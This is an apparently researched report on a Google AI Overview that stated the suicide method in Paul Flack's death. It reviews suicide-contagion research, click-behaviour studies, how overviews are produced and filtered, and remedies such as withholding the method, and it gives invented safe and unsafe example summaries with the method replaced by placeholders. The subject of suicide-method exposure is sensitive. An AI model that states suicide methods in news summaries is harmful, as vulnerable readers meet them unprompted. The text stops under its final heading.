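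Pitman and colleagues called for a study of what happened after the coverage of Caroline Flack's death, particularly among women her age and younger. No such study seems to have appeared. It would have been the most useful comparison for the coverage of her brother's death, with the same country, much of the same press and many of the same readers.

Domaradzki's *The Werther Effect, the Papageno Effect or No Effect?* (2021) reviewed 108 papers and reported that most point to a causal link between reporting and suicide. This count is only limited support, because many of the papers share the same weaknesses. Stronger evidence for an effect of celebrity coverage comes from the timing of the rise in suicides, its repetition in several countries and the larger increase in deaths by the reported method. The effect is probably real, but if unpublished null results are common, the true average increase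 is below 13%.

### Why the figures do not apply to one search summary

A ratio of 1.13 reflects everything that followed a celebrity's death, including front pages, broadcasts, social media posts and conversations between friends. Google's summary of Paul Flack's death was only a small part of what followed his. Estimating the summary's own effect would require knowing how many people saw it, how many of them had not already read the detail elsewhere, and what they would have read otherwise, none of which is public.

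Even a complete count of suicides in the UK could not show that the search summary contributed to a death, or that it was harmless. If about 540 people die by suicide in the UK in an average month, chance alone will often move the monthly total by as much as 45 in either direction. A rise of 70 might stand out, but one extra death, or five, would not.

### What carries over to an AI Overview

No study found by early December 2026 measures how AI search summaries or ordinary results pages affect suicidal thoughts or deaths. Kelsall, Gimbrone and colleagues (2024) come closest. They studied how the frequency of certain suicide-related Google searches by Americans related to suicide deaths between 2010 and 2021, but did not examine what Google displayed in response. The 2020 meta-analysis excluded studies of online searching because they do not distinguish people looking for help from people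 looking for harmful material.

Research on chatbots is only loosely relevant. *Suicide-Related Responses From AI Chatbots Through Application Programming Interfaces and Consumer-Facing Apps* describes a March 2026 test that graded the answers of five chatbots but did not follow what happened to readers. *Generative Artificial Intelligence Use and Adolescent Mental Health* cites a survey of 3,466 American adolescents, in which 13% reported that a chatbot had encouraged them to have suicidal thoughts. Such conversations are very different from a news summary, and a survey cannot show what effect they had.

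Any judgment of the Flack summary therefore has to rely on research on newspapers and broadcasts. The figure of 1.13 is for celebrity suicides, so it does not apply directly to the death of a celebrity's brother. A second death in the family may still have affected readers who had felt close to Caroline Flack. The coverage as a whole probably had a smaller effect than coverage of a famous entertainer's death, but there is no figure for the relatives of celebrities.

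The summary was also much shorter than a typical article, so it had less room to make readers identify with the person who died, which may reduce the risk. But even a short text can name a method, so that part of the risk hardly depends on length. *Social Media Influencers and the Papageno Effect* (2025) offers experimental evidence that social media posts about hope, healing and recovery can help to prevent suicide, even though posts are far shorter than the articles and films in earlier studies. Neither Agius nor Tobitt mentioned any message of that kind in Google's summary.

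People saw the summary because they had searched for something, whereas a newspaper shows a story to everyone who opens it. Some groups at higher risk are more likely to search for content about self-harm or suicide. *How do Australian social media users experience self-harm and suicide-related content?* reports an Australian survey in which young people with experience of suicidal thoughts, self-harm or suicide had about seven times the odds of having actively looked for such content online. But someone who types "Caroline Flack brother" is looking for news. Most people who made that search were probably no more vulnerable than newspaper readers, though no one knows how many were more vulnerable.

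Some people who read news of a suicide then look up the method. The University of Bristol reported that online look-ups of the method rose sixfold on the day details of Caroline Flack's death came out. Those readers had to make a further search, whereas Google's summary of her brother's death, by Agius's account, put the news and an explanation of how the method worked in one place. This may have mattered more to someone who had not thought of looking up the method than to someone who would have done so anyway.

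A trial that showed details of suicide methods to vulnerable people would be hard to justify, so direct evidence of harm may never exist. Google can study the question in other ways more easily than outside researchers, because it can find out which searches produced the summary, how long it stayed up and whether the people who saw it went on to search for the method or for help.

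## Why the position of a detail on the page matters

Nobody can measure how Google's summary affected its readers, but where Google put the method largely determined how many of them saw it. Prominence is how early and unavoidably a reader meets a piece of information. It is separate from accuracy (whether the information is true) and availability (whether someone who looks for it can find it). Nobody publicly disputed the method that newspapers gave for Paul Flack's death, and anyone could look it up. But a detail in the first line of a page also reaches people who would stop reading before the tenth.

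Mestas and Arendt (2023), in *A Longitudinal Dynamic Perspective on Quality in Journalism*, sort the advice to journalists on reporting suicide into four categories: information about the method, information about the location, personal details that help readers identify with the person who died, and prominence. They argue that a prominent story is more likely to be read. Their study of 14,638 newspaper articles from nineteenth-century Austria linked large amounts of poor reporting to rising suicide rates, but that result concerns poor reporting in general, not placement alone.

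There is little direct evidence that placement changes the harm. Hawley and colleagues' result for headlines was uncertain, and Marzano and colleagues found no stronger link. The argument therefore rests mostly on exposure. If reading about a method puts some people at risk, showing it to more people will probably do more harm, especially if many of them weren't looking for it.

### Where Google and the newspapers put the method

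On the morning of 2 July, Tobitt compared Google's summary with three newspaper stories. The last column of the table is an inference from the layout.

| Page | Where the method appeared | Who would meet it |
|---|---|---|
| Google's summary | First two paragraphs, above the publishers' links, and again just after "show more" | Anyone who searched and read the top of the page |
| Daily Star | Subheading directly under the headline | Anyone who opened the story |
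| Metro | Third paragraph | Anyone who opened the story and read that far |
| The Times | Nowhere in the linked story | Nobody reading that version |

Tobitt wrote that news stories rarely make such details as prominent as some AI summaries have. The Daily Star's story was an exception, because its readers would have reached the method about as quickly as readers of Google's summary. The main difference is that the Star's readers had chosen to open a story about the death, while Agius had not.

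The three newspapers each handled the suicide method differently. A Times reader would not have seen it at all, and a Metro reader had a couple of paragraphs to stop before reaching it. Google's summary made the method harder to avoid than any of the three newspapers had.

The comparison is limited because Tobitt checked the stories about a day and a half after Agius's search, and editors may have moved or cut details in the meantime. She also named only three newspapers, and others may have been more or less careful.

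### The headlines of February 2020

After the inquest into Caroline Flack's own death opened in February 2020, The Independent's *After Caroline Flack’s death, sensationalising suicide should be the last thing* criticised Mail Online, the Telegraph and the Sun for how they promoted their reports. Mail Online had included the method in a notification to its app users, and the other two had put it in homepage headlines.

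The writer thought the articles themselves followed best practice, and they gave no further details about the method. But the writer argued that far more people would see a headline or notification than read the article, so careless promotion undid the careful reporting. The writer gave no figures, but the claim is hard to doubt for notifications, which appear on a phone's home screen whether or not its owner wants to read about the death.

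A second comment piece in The Independent called for more voluntary restraint and tighter industry codes. The 2023 review of the Editors' Code did not tighten the code.

The first piece quoted all three offending lines in full, repeating the method to its readers while explaining why newspapers shouldn't promote it. By the writer's own reasoning, this was a lesser fault because the quotations were in the body of the article. In 2024, however, The Independent put the method in a headline about the death of former England cricketer Graham Thorpe. The mental health charity Second Step said its pressure had led the newspaper to rethink how it covers such deaths.

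In 2020 the newspapers' own promotion separated the method from a careful article. Google's system did much the same thing in 2026 when it took the method out of news stories and put it above the links to them. An editor who had moved the method down to the third paragraph had no control over where Google would put it.

### What people do when a summary appears

The Independent's writer had to assume that most people stop at the headline, but there is now experimental evidence on AI Overviews. For *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic*, Agarwal and Sen (2026) recruited 1,065 people in the United States who used Google in Chrome on a desktop computer. Each participant installed a browser extension that recorded their searches and clicks for up to two weeks in January and February 2026.

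The researchers randomly assigned the participants to three groups. In the control group, 396 people saw Google's results as usual. For another 374, the extension deleted any AI Overview before they saw it and moved the other results up. The remaining 295 were sent to AI Mode, but so many of them dropped out or found ways around it that the researchers treated this group's results as exploratory.

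The main comparison covers only searches for which Google had an AI Overview to show, about 42% of the total.

| Outcome per search | Overview shown | Overview hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Average clicks on ordinary results and other outside links, excluding adverts | 0.38 | 0.61 |
| Searches that ended without such a click | 72% | 54% |

The overviews therefore cut these clicks by 38% and raised the share of searches without a click by a relative 33%, or 18 percentage points. When Google had no overview to show, the two groups behaved almost identically, which is good evidence that the overviews caused the difference. The paper's revision of 17 June 2026 changed the figures to 39.8% and 34.5%, according to PPC Land, a marketing trade site.

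Position seems to have mattered a great deal. More than 80% of the overviews were at the very top of the page, and for those searches people made 0.32 clicks per search with the overview and 0.60 without it. When the overview was lower down, hiding it made almost no difference (0.68 against 0.69). This fits the idea that people stop at whatever comes first, but doesn't prove it, because Agarwal and Sen did not randomise the position, and Google may place overviews lower for searches where people intend to click anyway.

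For *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages*, Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues (2026) tracked the browsing of 900 American adults in March 2025. People clicked a search result on 8% of visits to pages with an overview and 15% of visits to pages without one. They ended their browsing session on 26% of visits with an overview and 16% without, though the researchers counted leaving the browser for as little as five seconds as an ending. The study was observational. The researchers also collected the results pages in April, so some people may have seen a different page from the one in the data.

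The closest British figures come from Sistrix, a company that measures websites' visibility in search. It estimates that the share of people clicking the first result falls from 27% to 11% when an overview tops the page (Tobitt, 2026, *Health coverage is getting killed by Google AI Overviews*).

None of these studies looked at searches about suicides, and news of a death may make people more curious than usual, but the experiment's averages allow a rough estimate. If 1,000 people searched for news of a death and saw no overview, about 460 would click through to a website. If the headlines and extracts on the results page didn't give the method, only some of those 460 would open a story that did and read far enough to find it. If an overview opened with the method, nearly all 1,000 could see it. The number exposed would at least double, unless many people skipped the overview.

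The same figures also give a reason to show an overview. With one on the page, only about 280 of the 1,000 would click through. An overview that confirmed the death but left out the method would therefore keep some people away from stories like the Daily Star's, and fewer people might see the method than if Google had shown no overview.

### What readers miss when they don't click

News stories about a suicide often include material that makes the main fact safer to read, such as the support services listed at the end of STV News's report or a reminder that a cause of death is provisional. People who stop at an overview see this material only if the overview includes it, and they miss later corrections to the stories, such as the cuts the Times appears to have made.

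Google's overviews link to their sources, but people rarely follow the links. Chapekis and colleagues found that people clicked a cited source on about 1% of visits to pages with an overview. Agarwal and Sen reported in their revised results that about 8% of all clicks were on citations inside overviews.

Chapekis and colleagues note that a mobile screen may show no links to sources until the user presses "show more". With that layout, someone who wanted to check where Google got its account of Paul Flack's death would have had to open the text that repeated the method.

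This loss is easy to overstate. Many people who open a news story never reach the helpline number at the bottom, and the Daily Star's readers saw the method before any context the story gave. Agarwal and Sen also found that overviews changed how many people clicked through to websites, but those who did spent about as long there whether or not they had seen an overview.

The overviews also seemed to offer people little benefit. Participants who never saw one rated the quality of Google's information, and the ease of finding it, about as highly as those who did. Agarwal and Sen were concerned with publishers' traffic rather than readers' safety, but they concluded that any remedy should consider where the summary appears on the page.

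### Apple's news notifications

An earlier dispute about AI summaries of news was over accuracy. In December 2024 Apple had just launched Apple Intelligence in the UK, which included AI summaries of phone notifications. Some iPhone users saw a summary under the name of BBC News that falsely claimed Luigi Mangione, the man accused of murdering the American insurance executive Brian Thompson, had harmed himself. The BBC had not reported this and complained to Apple. BBC News said the other two items in the notification were accurate.

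Apple did not respond until January 2025, when it promised an update to make it clearer that AI had written the summaries. Critics said this was not enough, and Apple then suspended the summaries for news and entertainment apps, as BBC News' *Apple suspends error-strewn AI generated news alerts* reported. The press freedom group Reporters Without Borders wanted the feature to stay off until there was "zero risk" of inaccurate headlines.

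The news summaries returned in a test version of Apple's software in July 2025 and reached all users with iOS 26 that autumn. Users now choose whether to turn them on, and those who do see a warning in red, quoted in 9to5Mac's *iOS 26 beta 4 re-enables Apple Intelligence notification summaries for news apps*: "Summarization may change the meaning of original headlines. Verify information." Each summary also has a label naming Apple Intelligence as its author. A month after the full release, a writer for 9to5Mac couldn't recall seeing an error since the feature came back, which is encouraging but only one person's experience.

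Most of these changes would have done little to help someone who searched for Caroline Flack's brother. A summary can meet even the "zero risk" standard and still open with a method of suicide. A label shows who wrote the text but leaves the detail where it was, and advice to verify it could lead readers to look for more. The most useful change would have been an option to turn summaries off, because it would have let people avoid the text.

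BBC News argued in its analysis of Apple's decision that displaying AI-written text prominently, including at the top of search results, implies that the text is reliable. If so, the position of Google's summary may have added to the "illusion of definitiveness" that Sparkes complained of.

### Two test cases

An objection based on prominence is much weaker when someone searches "how did Paul Flack die", because that person has asked for something close to the detail and will not come across it by accident. Any objection to naming the method in the answer then has to rest mainly on the risk of the detail itself. The charities' reasons for leaving it out still apply, since someone at risk may also search for this.

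Even so, people who ask how someone died often want to know whether it was an illness, an accident or suicide. A summary could report that the court had heard a provisional cause of death pointing to suicide, and that the inquest was still open, without mentioning the method. That would be enough for many of them, and those who wanted more detail could choose to open a news story.

Google is also much more likely to write a summary when a search is phrased as a question. In *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026) ran 55,393 trending searches in the United States in March and April 2026 and got an overview for 64.7% of the questions but only 9.5% of the rest. "Caroline Flack brother" is not phrased as a question, so the people who saw the method in the overview had used a kind of search that usually brings up no summary.

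A newspaper headline that names the method can also appear as an ordinary search result. People can read it without clicking, and in Agarwal and Sen's experiment more than half of the searches ended without a click even when the overview was hidden. Judged by prominence alone, such a headline at the top of the results is nearly as bad as Google's summary. The headline carries the newspaper's name and its editor can rewrite it, but neither helps someone who has already read it.

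Anyone who objects to the summary because of its position should therefore object to that headline too, as The Independent's writer did in 2020. Removing AI Overviews would not keep methods off the top of Google's results if newspapers put them in headlines. In this case, though, Tobitt named no newspaper that had done so. The most prominent mention she found in the press was in the Daily Star's subheading, which readers would normally see only after opening the story.

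## How an AI Overview is produced and why Google's safeguards may have missed this one

Google's software first determines whether to show an AI Overview for a search, a step known as triggering. If so, it retrieves web pages, and a customised version of Gemini, Google's language model, writes a summary from them. Filters are meant to stop any text that breaks Google's content policies. The summary then appears on the results page with links to some of its sources.

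Google has described these steps in general terms but has not explained the Flack summary. People outside the company can only infer, from its documents and from external tests, which step failed or whether any step failed by Google's own standards.

### Deciding whether to show an overview

According to Google's public guide *AI Overviews and AI Mode in Search* (May 2025), overviews should appear where they add something to the ordinary results and Google has high confidence in the answer. Google also says it aims to keep them off queries about "highly sensitive, explicit or dangerous topics". The guide doesn't list these topics, but suicide is presumably one of them.

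The search "Caroline Flack brother" doesn't mention death, and a month earlier it would have been a harmless question about a celebrity's family. If Google's software judges sensitivity mainly from the words of a search, it had little indication that this one was sensitive. The software could also have checked the newest matching pages, which reported a death, but Google does not say whether it does this when deciding to show an AI Overview.

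An audit of adult content gives this explanation some support. *The Impact of AI Search on the Online Content Ecosystem* (2026) reports that Google produced an overview for 190 (38%) of 500 post titles from adult sections of the forum site Reddit when they were entered as searches on 2 April 2026. The paper attributes this to many of the titles reading like ordinary searches once separated from their pictures. Innocent wording can therefore get a sensitive subject past the first check.

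None of those 190 overviews cited an adult page, so a later safeguard seems to have worked. But a filter designed to recognise pornography would not reject a news story in the Times.

### What Google has said about news

Around late May 2024, Google wrote in a blog post that it aimed "to not show AI Overviews for hard news topics", because answers about those need to be current and correct. In the middle of that month, as the feature launched in the United States, nearly a quarter of news-related searches there returned an AI-written summary (Ponsford, 2024, *‘Devastating’ potential impact of Google AI Overviews on publisher visibility revealed*). Later in May, Google's head of news partnerships, Jaffer Zaidi, told a publishers' conference that "overly summarising" news ran counter to the company's mission (Tobitt, 2024, *Early signs show Google AI Overviews won’t mean ‘dramatic downward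 dive’*).

Google then weakened the wording. The March 2025 version of the guide, *AI Overviews and the AI Mode experiment in Search* (2025), said only that overviews "may not appear" for current events or breaking stories. The May 2025 version dropped that sentence and a similar remark about current events in its pages on AI Mode, but kept the line about highly sensitive topics.

The deletion doesn't prove that Google had changed its policy. That same month, Zaidi told another publishers' conference that "AI Overviews are purposefully not triggered for hard news queries", as quoted in Search Engine Roundtable's *AI Overviews Showing For Breaking News More Often And Above Top Stories* (2026).

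Research from the same period fits poorly with what Zaidi said. Shir Weinbrand, a doctoral student in Australia, analysed more than 17,000 results pages from April to June 2025 and found overviews on nearly half of the political and news searches, according to ADM+S Centre's *Google AI search summaries vary across political and news searches, study finds* (2026). Some of those searches were about long-running political issues, which Google might not class as hard news. The study also found that searches about news events tended to get leaner summaries, which suggests Google was still somewhat cautious about news.

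By March 2026, the trade site Search Engine Roundtable was noticing overviews on breaking news more often. Previously, they had tended to appear only some time after a story broke. In the Flack case, an overview was showing on the evening of the day the press reported the death. Four weeks later, Tobitt (2026) wrote in *Google adds Top Stories links to many news-related AI summaries* that Google was increasingly using overviews to summarise breaking news.

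The most recent wording is in Google's help page *Find information in faster & easier ways with AI Overviews*. In June 2026, the month Paul Flack died, the page said overviews appear when Google's systems determine that generative AI can be "especially helpful", and it listed no exception for news or sensitive topics. Google does not appear to have publicly withdrawn its 2024 aim, but its guidance to users no longer included it.

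Even the original aim might not have covered this search. Google did not define hard news in its statements, and its software could easily have treated the death of a television presenter's brother as entertainment. The reasons Google gave also concerned out-of-date and incorrect answers, so a rule based on them would protect people from an accurate account of a suicide method only incidentally.

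### How often searches like this one get an overview

The best public figures come from Xu and colleagues, who took their searches from Google's lists of what was trending in the United States. They ran each search from Virginia in a browser with no history, so earlier browsing could not affect the results. The trade press has published two other sets of figures. NewzDash, which tracks news in search results, released its figures in March 2026, and Search Engine Roundtable's *Google AI Overviews Show Less Often For Breaking News* (2026) reproduced them. MediaPost reported rates from Define Media Group, whose data come mainly from its own clients.

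| Kind of search | Share with an overview | Source |
|---|---|---|
| All trending searches | 13.7% | Xu and colleagues |
| Entertainment | 16.3% | Xu and colleagues |
| Three words, not phrased as a question | 12.6% | Xu and colleagues |
| Entertainment | 24.2% | NewzDash |
| Breaking news and major headlines | 5.4% | NewzDash |
| Arts and entertainment | 16.2% | Define Media Group |
| News | 15.1% | Define Media Group |

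"Caroline Flack brother" fits several of these rows. It has three words, isn't a question, and concerned a celebrity's family and a story that had just broken. Depending on the row, about one in 20 to one in four such searches would get an overview. Xu and colleagues found overviews on only 3.4% of two-word searches, so someone who typed just "Paul Flack" may have been less likely to see one, though nobody reported trying that search.

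These rates are averages over many searches, so they don't show how likely any single search is to produce an overview. Some searches may produce one nearly every time and others never. Agius and Press Gazette both got an overview when they searched the same words a day and a half apart, which suggests that this search produced one fairly reliably that week.

In June 2026 Google began putting its Top Stories box, a row of links to news articles, inside some overviews. *Top Stories in AI Overviews* (Shehata, 2026) reports that among British entertainment searches with a Top Stories box, 31.5% had the box inside an overview. At least 31.5% of these searches therefore had an overview, and the true share could be higher because the box may have appeared below other overviews. The data covered the 30 days to 28 July, which includes both known Flack searches. The figure is relevant only if "Caroline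 Flack brother" also brought up a Top Stories box. That is likely for a fresh news story, but neither Agius nor Press Gazette mentioned one.

An earlier NewzDash study of more than 10,000 trending news terms found overviews on only 3.9% of them, according to Search Engine Journal's *Google’s AI Overviews Appear In 3.9% Of Trending News Searches, Study Finds*. The mix of searches may have changed between the studies, but the difference is large. Google seems to have once been cautious about showing overviews for news, and to have become much less so by the summer of 2026.

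### Choosing the pages

After deciding to show an overview, Google uses its ordinary ranking systems to find reliable and relevant pages. For what it calls "Your Money or Your Life" queries, where poor information could do serious damage, Google says it applies stricter standards to sources.

Outside tests reflect Google's preference for reliable sources. Xu and colleagues scored websites' credibility from 0 to 1, and the sites cited in overviews averaged 0.73, compared with 0.65 for those on the first page of results. This preference was little help in the Flack case because established newspapers had printed the method. Nothing in Google's guide suggests that its software checks whether an article follows reporting guidelines.

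Careful reporting at the top of the ordinary results would not necessarily have helped either. Xu and colleagues found that nearly 30% of the domains cited in overviews did not appear on the first page of results for the same search. An overview can therefore show searchers a detail from a newspaper report that they would not otherwise have seen.

Agius wanted to know whether a man had died and got an account of how he died. The most likely reason is that the news reports contained both. Another possibility is that Google's software ran its own search for the cause of death. In AI Mode, Google runs several related searches at once and combines the results, a technique it calls "query fan-out". The guide describes this only for AI Mode, but if overviews work in a similar way, a search for the brother's name could have triggered another for the cause of his death.

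### Writing the summary

Gemini then condenses the pages into a few paragraphs. Common Sense Media's *Google Search*, the child-safety group's July 2026 assessment, argues that points repeated by many sources are the most likely to remain. If so, every newspaper that reported the method from the same court hearing made it more likely to appear. Newspapers that left the method out did not offset this, because an omission gives the model no text to summarise.

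The same process could explain why the summary sounded certain, because software that reduces several articles to one sentence can easily drop a word like "provisional". Common Sense Media criticized AI Overviews in general for sounding more certain than their sources.

Google wrote in 2024 that AI Overviews usually go wrong because the system has misread the query or the language of a page, or because little good information is available. The Flack summary doesn't fit any of these explanations well. The search had a clear answer, many newspapers had covered the death, and nobody publicly disputed the method.

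### Why an accurate summary can still be unsafe

Google's main assurance about overviews is that they show only information that web pages support. Xu and colleagues tested this by breaking 7,491 overviews into 98,020 factual claims. They then used another company's language model to compare each claim with the cited pages. Human reviewers checked a sample of 100 of the model's verdicts and agreed with 98.

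The cited pages did not support 11.0% of the claims. No cited page mentioned the claim in 7.0% of cases, a cited page contradicted it in 2.7%, and the cited pages disagreed with one another in 1.4%. The true rate may be lower because the researchers could not read social media pages. If those pages supported every claim in the overviews that cited them, the rate would fall to about 5.3%.

These figures matter to anyone relying on an overview for facts, but they are almost no help in judging safety. The test checks whether a claim matches its source, not whether it should appear. An overview that accurately repeated Paul Flack's method from a newspaper would get full marks, and so would one that only confirmed his death, because the test does not penalise omissions. Google could have left the method out without making the summary less faithful to its sources.

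The test could also miss a dropped qualification. Xu and colleagues counted a claim as supported even if the sources backed it only in broader or less specific terms. A flat statement that someone died by suicide might therefore pass even if the newspapers had called the cause provisional.

Citing more credible sites would not solve this problem, and it may not make overviews more faithful to their sources. Xu and colleagues found almost no relationship between the credibility of the cited sites and the share of claims those sites supported.

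### The rule on dangerous content

Google's final safeguard is its content policies. These are stricter for special features of the results page than for ordinary links, because people may take the way a feature presents information as a sign of quality or credibility. Google had accepted this about its search features years before Sparkes made a similar complaint, that overviews give an illusion of definitiveness.

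The most relevant rule bans content that "could directly facilitate serious and immediate harm to people or animals". It covers self-harm but does not name suicide. Google last updated the rule in September 2022, well before AI Overviews existed. In July 2026, Common Sense Media noted that Google's search content policies mentioned neither AI Overviews nor AI Mode. The rule probably applies to AI Overviews anyway, because the 2025 guide says they follow Google's overall content policies and some of its policies for search features, and the help page calls them a core search feature.

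It is less clear that the Flack summary broke the rule. The rule could be read broadly to cover any explanation of how a method works, since that could help someone to use it. But the words "directly" and "immediate" suggest a narrower reading that covers only instructions or encouragement. Agius said the summary named the method and explained its effect, but she did not say that it told readers what to do. Google also bans gratuitously graphic material, but a plain statement of a cause of death would probably be allowed under that rule as well.

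Samaritans and Mind ask journalists to leave out the method even when a report contains nothing like instructions. Google's rule therefore seems to allow some material that the reporting guidelines advise against. The filter may have missed a violation, or it may have worked as Google intended and let through something Google does not forbid.

In 2024 Google said it had found a policy violation on fewer than one in every 7 million unique queries with an overview. That figure includes only violations of Google's own policies that Google found. If those policies allow a news summary to mention a suicide method, the Flack summary would not have been counted, however many people saw it.

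### Crisis queries and news queries

Google has built most of its published protections on suicide around crisis queries, which are searches suggesting that the user may be at risk, such as a statement that they want to die. A news query is a search for facts about an event, in this case another person's death.

Google lists those protections in *Regulation 28 Report to Prevent Future Deaths* (2025), a letter dated 3 December 2025 that replies to a London coroner. The coroner had sent Google a report of the kind coroners write when they believe that action could prevent further deaths. Google says it shows boxes with helpline details, ranks results differently for suicide and self-harm queries, and bans content that could directly facilitate serious harm from its search features. For users it knows to be children, it also turns on and locks SafeSearch, its filter for explicit material, and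 adds a UK-specific filter.

The letter doesn't mention AI Overviews. It describes Google Search as an index that returns links in order of relevance, although by then Google had been putting AI-written text above those links for more than a year. It gives two examples of why people search for suicide, to manage their own thoughts in a crisis and to support someone they love, but doesn't mention checking whether a news story is true.

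If Google's software did not class "Caroline Flack brother" as a suicide query, it may not have applied the special ranking or shown the helpline box.

Common Sense Media's tests show that Google's protections are unreliable even for the searches they are designed for. Its researchers ran 2,624 test interactions between 19 May and 1 July 2026, using accounts set up as belonging to an 11-year-old and a 15-year-old in the San Francisco area. The mental health tests of AI Overviews and AI Mode each included 214 prompts that clearly called for a helpline or a medical referral. AI Overviews provided one for 58% of these prompts and AI Mode for 77%.

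AI Overviews detected 71% of explicit suicidal statements and about half of indirect ones, such as "I don't see the point in doing anything anymore". AI Mode gave a helpline or a medical referral in 96% of its suicide tests, just above the 95% that Common Sense Media requires. The group concluded that Google already had a safer system and had chosen not to use it in overviews. That is plausible, although AI Mode also has the advantage of access to earlier messages in the same conversation.

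Declining to write an answer was not always safe either. When a tester told AI Mode that they felt like a burden to their family, it returned only a list of links, including some to forums where people discuss suicidal thoughts.

Google said it could not reproduce many of the results and called the test queries "ambiguous and contrived", according to *Google fires back at report claiming Search's AI tools are unsafe* (McNeal, 2026). It also said that its AI features show disclaimers or web links for sensitive topics, and that academic and clinical experts had helped develop its crisis helpline features. The indirect statements among the queries are somewhat ambiguous, because people might make them without being suicidal, but the explicit statements are much less so.

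The failure to reproduce results is also hard to interpret. Google saw a draft before publication and told Common Sense Media that it had made changes to address some of the prompts. Those changes could have altered the answers, which also vary from one search to the next.

The test results and Google's reply are weak evidence about Paul Flack's case. The researchers mostly measured whether Google noticed that a child was in trouble and offered help. They also tested recent news, including a celebrity's plea in a criminal case, and found both features fully accurate about 75% of the time. But they did not check whether reports of a death followed guidelines on suicide, so an overview that correctly stated Paul Flack's method could have passed.

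Even a perfect detector of crisis queries would probably have let this search through, and rightly, since nothing in the words suggests that the person typing them is at risk. But someone with suicidal thoughts may also look up a celebrity's brother after seeing the news, as Agius did. Google could not tell from those three words that the person was at risk, so the only dependable protection for them would be a summary that was safe for everyone.

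### Citing a page that no longer contains the detail

Google cited the Times for the method, but the linked story did not contain it when Tobitt checked. Google could have come to cite such a page in at least three ways.

The simplest explanation is an outdated copy. Google's software works largely from an index of pages it has already visited, rather than reading the live web for every search. If the Times cut the detail after Google's last visit, the index could have kept the old text until the next one.

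The detail could also have come from another page. Common Sense Media points out that a link in an AI Overview means only that the system consulted the page, which is weaker than the support a footnote in a book normally indicates. One overview cited both Metro and the Times, and Metro's story still named the method, so Google's software may have taken the detail from Metro and attached both links.

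Finally, Google might have generated the summary while the Times story still contained the method, then saved the text and shown it again later. Reusing the answer to a popular search would save computing power. But Common Sense Media says AI Overviews generate a fresh response to each search, and when it repeated identical history questions, 43% got materially different answers. This makes a saved answer less likely than the other two explanations, but doesn't rule it out for a news story that many people were looking up at once.

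Xu and colleagues found a similar mismatch with weather forecasts. Overviews gave temperatures and chances of rain that no longer matched the cited pages, because those pages had changed by the time the researchers collected them, often hours or days later. Only 48% of claims appeared to have support in the category that included most of these searches. The researchers reasonably treated this as a measurement flaw, since the overviews had been correct when Google produced them.

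An old copy of a news story can undo an editor's decision to make the story safer. If the Times removed the method out of concern for its readers, Google's summary accurately reflected a version the newspaper no longer wanted people to read.

Publishers can't easily find out which of these things happened. In June 2026 the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), the UK's competition regulator, imposed new rules on Google, partly because publishers lacked information about how its AI uses their pages (CMA, *Publisher Conduct Requirement*, 2026).

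### Putting the summary on the page

In its guide, Google says little about which facts an overview should put first. It says it reviews overviews for qualities such as factuality, length, format and clarity. An opening sentence that gives a method of suicide could do well on all four. None of the qualities Google names covers whether a detail might distress people who read it without warning, though Google may have other checks it has not published.

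Google had a layout that gave publishers more space. When Press Gazette searched for a political story on 30 July, the overview showed an introductory sentence and then a row of headlines from the BBC, the Guardian and Caring Times. In the Flack search, two paragraphs of text came before the links to publishers. The headline layout would have left less room for detail, but its introductory sentence could still have named a method.

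Google's help page says that AI Overviews are a core feature that users cannot turn off. For people who don't want to see them, it suggests the Web filter, which shows only links, but users can select it only after they have searched. The button for reporting a bad overview is at the bottom of the summary.

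## Ways to keep a suicide method out of a search summary

Google could have shown no AI Overview for a recent death, or shown one that left out the method and listed places to get help. Newspapers could have withheld the passage about the method from Google's AI features. Google can also remove a summary after a complaint, as it did for some health searches in January 2026.

| Remedy | What it would prevent | What it would cost | Who must act |
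|---|---|---|---|
| No overview for a recent death | Any harmful detail in an overview | Quick confirmation of the death; more visits to stories that may give the method | Google |
| An overview with a helpline and no method | The method at the top of the page, and some visits to stories that give it | Checking, and some harmless summaries blocked | Google |
| Publishers withhold the passage | One publisher's text reaching the overview | Newsroom effort and, with some controls, fewer visitors | Every publisher that printed the method |
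| Removal after a complaint | Later readers seeing the same summary | Earlier readers have already seen it | Someone who notices, then Google |

A safe summary would do the most good if Google could produce one reliably. Showing no overview is the best fallback when it can't.

### Showing no overview for a recent death

Google would first have to recognise that a search concerns a death, even when the query doesn't mention one. "Caroline Flack brother" gave no sign of a death, but the newest matching pages did. Google's software already retrieves such pages to write a summary, so it could cancel the overview at that point.

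The rule would be simpler if it covered all recent deaths. Google would not have to work out how someone died, which is often unclear in the first few days. Readers also could not take a missing overview as a sign of suicide. People would lose the overview for an actor who died of old age, but they would still have the news stories just below.

Google would also have to decide what counts as recent. A month would probably cover the days when most people search, and it matches the typical follow-up of 28 days in the studies of celebrity suicides. But the length of the follow-up doesn't show when the risk ends. Waiting for the inquest would answer Sparkes's objection better, but in Norfolk that can take more than two years.

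The main weakness of withdrawing an overview is that people could still see the method in the ordinary results. After Google withdrew overviews for two searches about liver tests, people saw short excerpts from those results instead, according to Gizmodo's *Google Pulls Some Health-Related AI Overviews* (2026). In the Flack case, an excerpt could have contained a newspaper's sentence about the method. More people would also have clicked through to news stories, and some would have seen the method in the Daily Star's subheading. Google would need to apply the same rule in AI Mode, or the method could appear again in the answer to a follow-up question.

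### Writing a summary without the method

The two summaries below are about an invented man, Martin Quill, and answer a search for "Dana Quill brother". The first has the same faults as the summary Agius described, plus one that is common in newspapers.

> **Unsafe:** Martin Quill, the brother of singer Dana Quill, died by suicide on 4 May, aged 47, after losing his job. He died by [method], which caused [effect on the body]. [Place and account of the discovery.]

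> **Safe:** Martin Quill, the brother of singer Dana Quill, has died aged 47. His family confirmed his death on 5 May. A coroner has opened an inquest but has not yet reached a conclusion. If you are struggling, you can ring Samaritans free, day or night, on 116 123.

The safe version leaves out the method and its effect entirely. A vaguer phrase would be riskier because readers could often guess the method, and the effect alone can reveal it. The safe version also leaves out the place and the discovery of the body, because these details can hint at the method too and don't help someone who only wants to know whether the man has died.

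It also drops the claim that he died because he lost his job. Suicide rarely has a single cause, and a reader who has just lost a job might see their own situation in the sentence.

The summary would mention the inquest instead of stating that he died by suicide. If the coroner later concludes that it was suicide, Google could add that, since the charities don't object to it. The summary would still not need to give the method.

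Finally, the safe version gives a helpline in the opening text, where people will see it without pressing "show more". Any text behind that button would have to follow the same rules to protect people who keep reading.

The safe summary still answers the question behind the search. It also makes fewer claims than the unsafe one, so Google has fewer chances to get something wrong.

### Whether software can check the result

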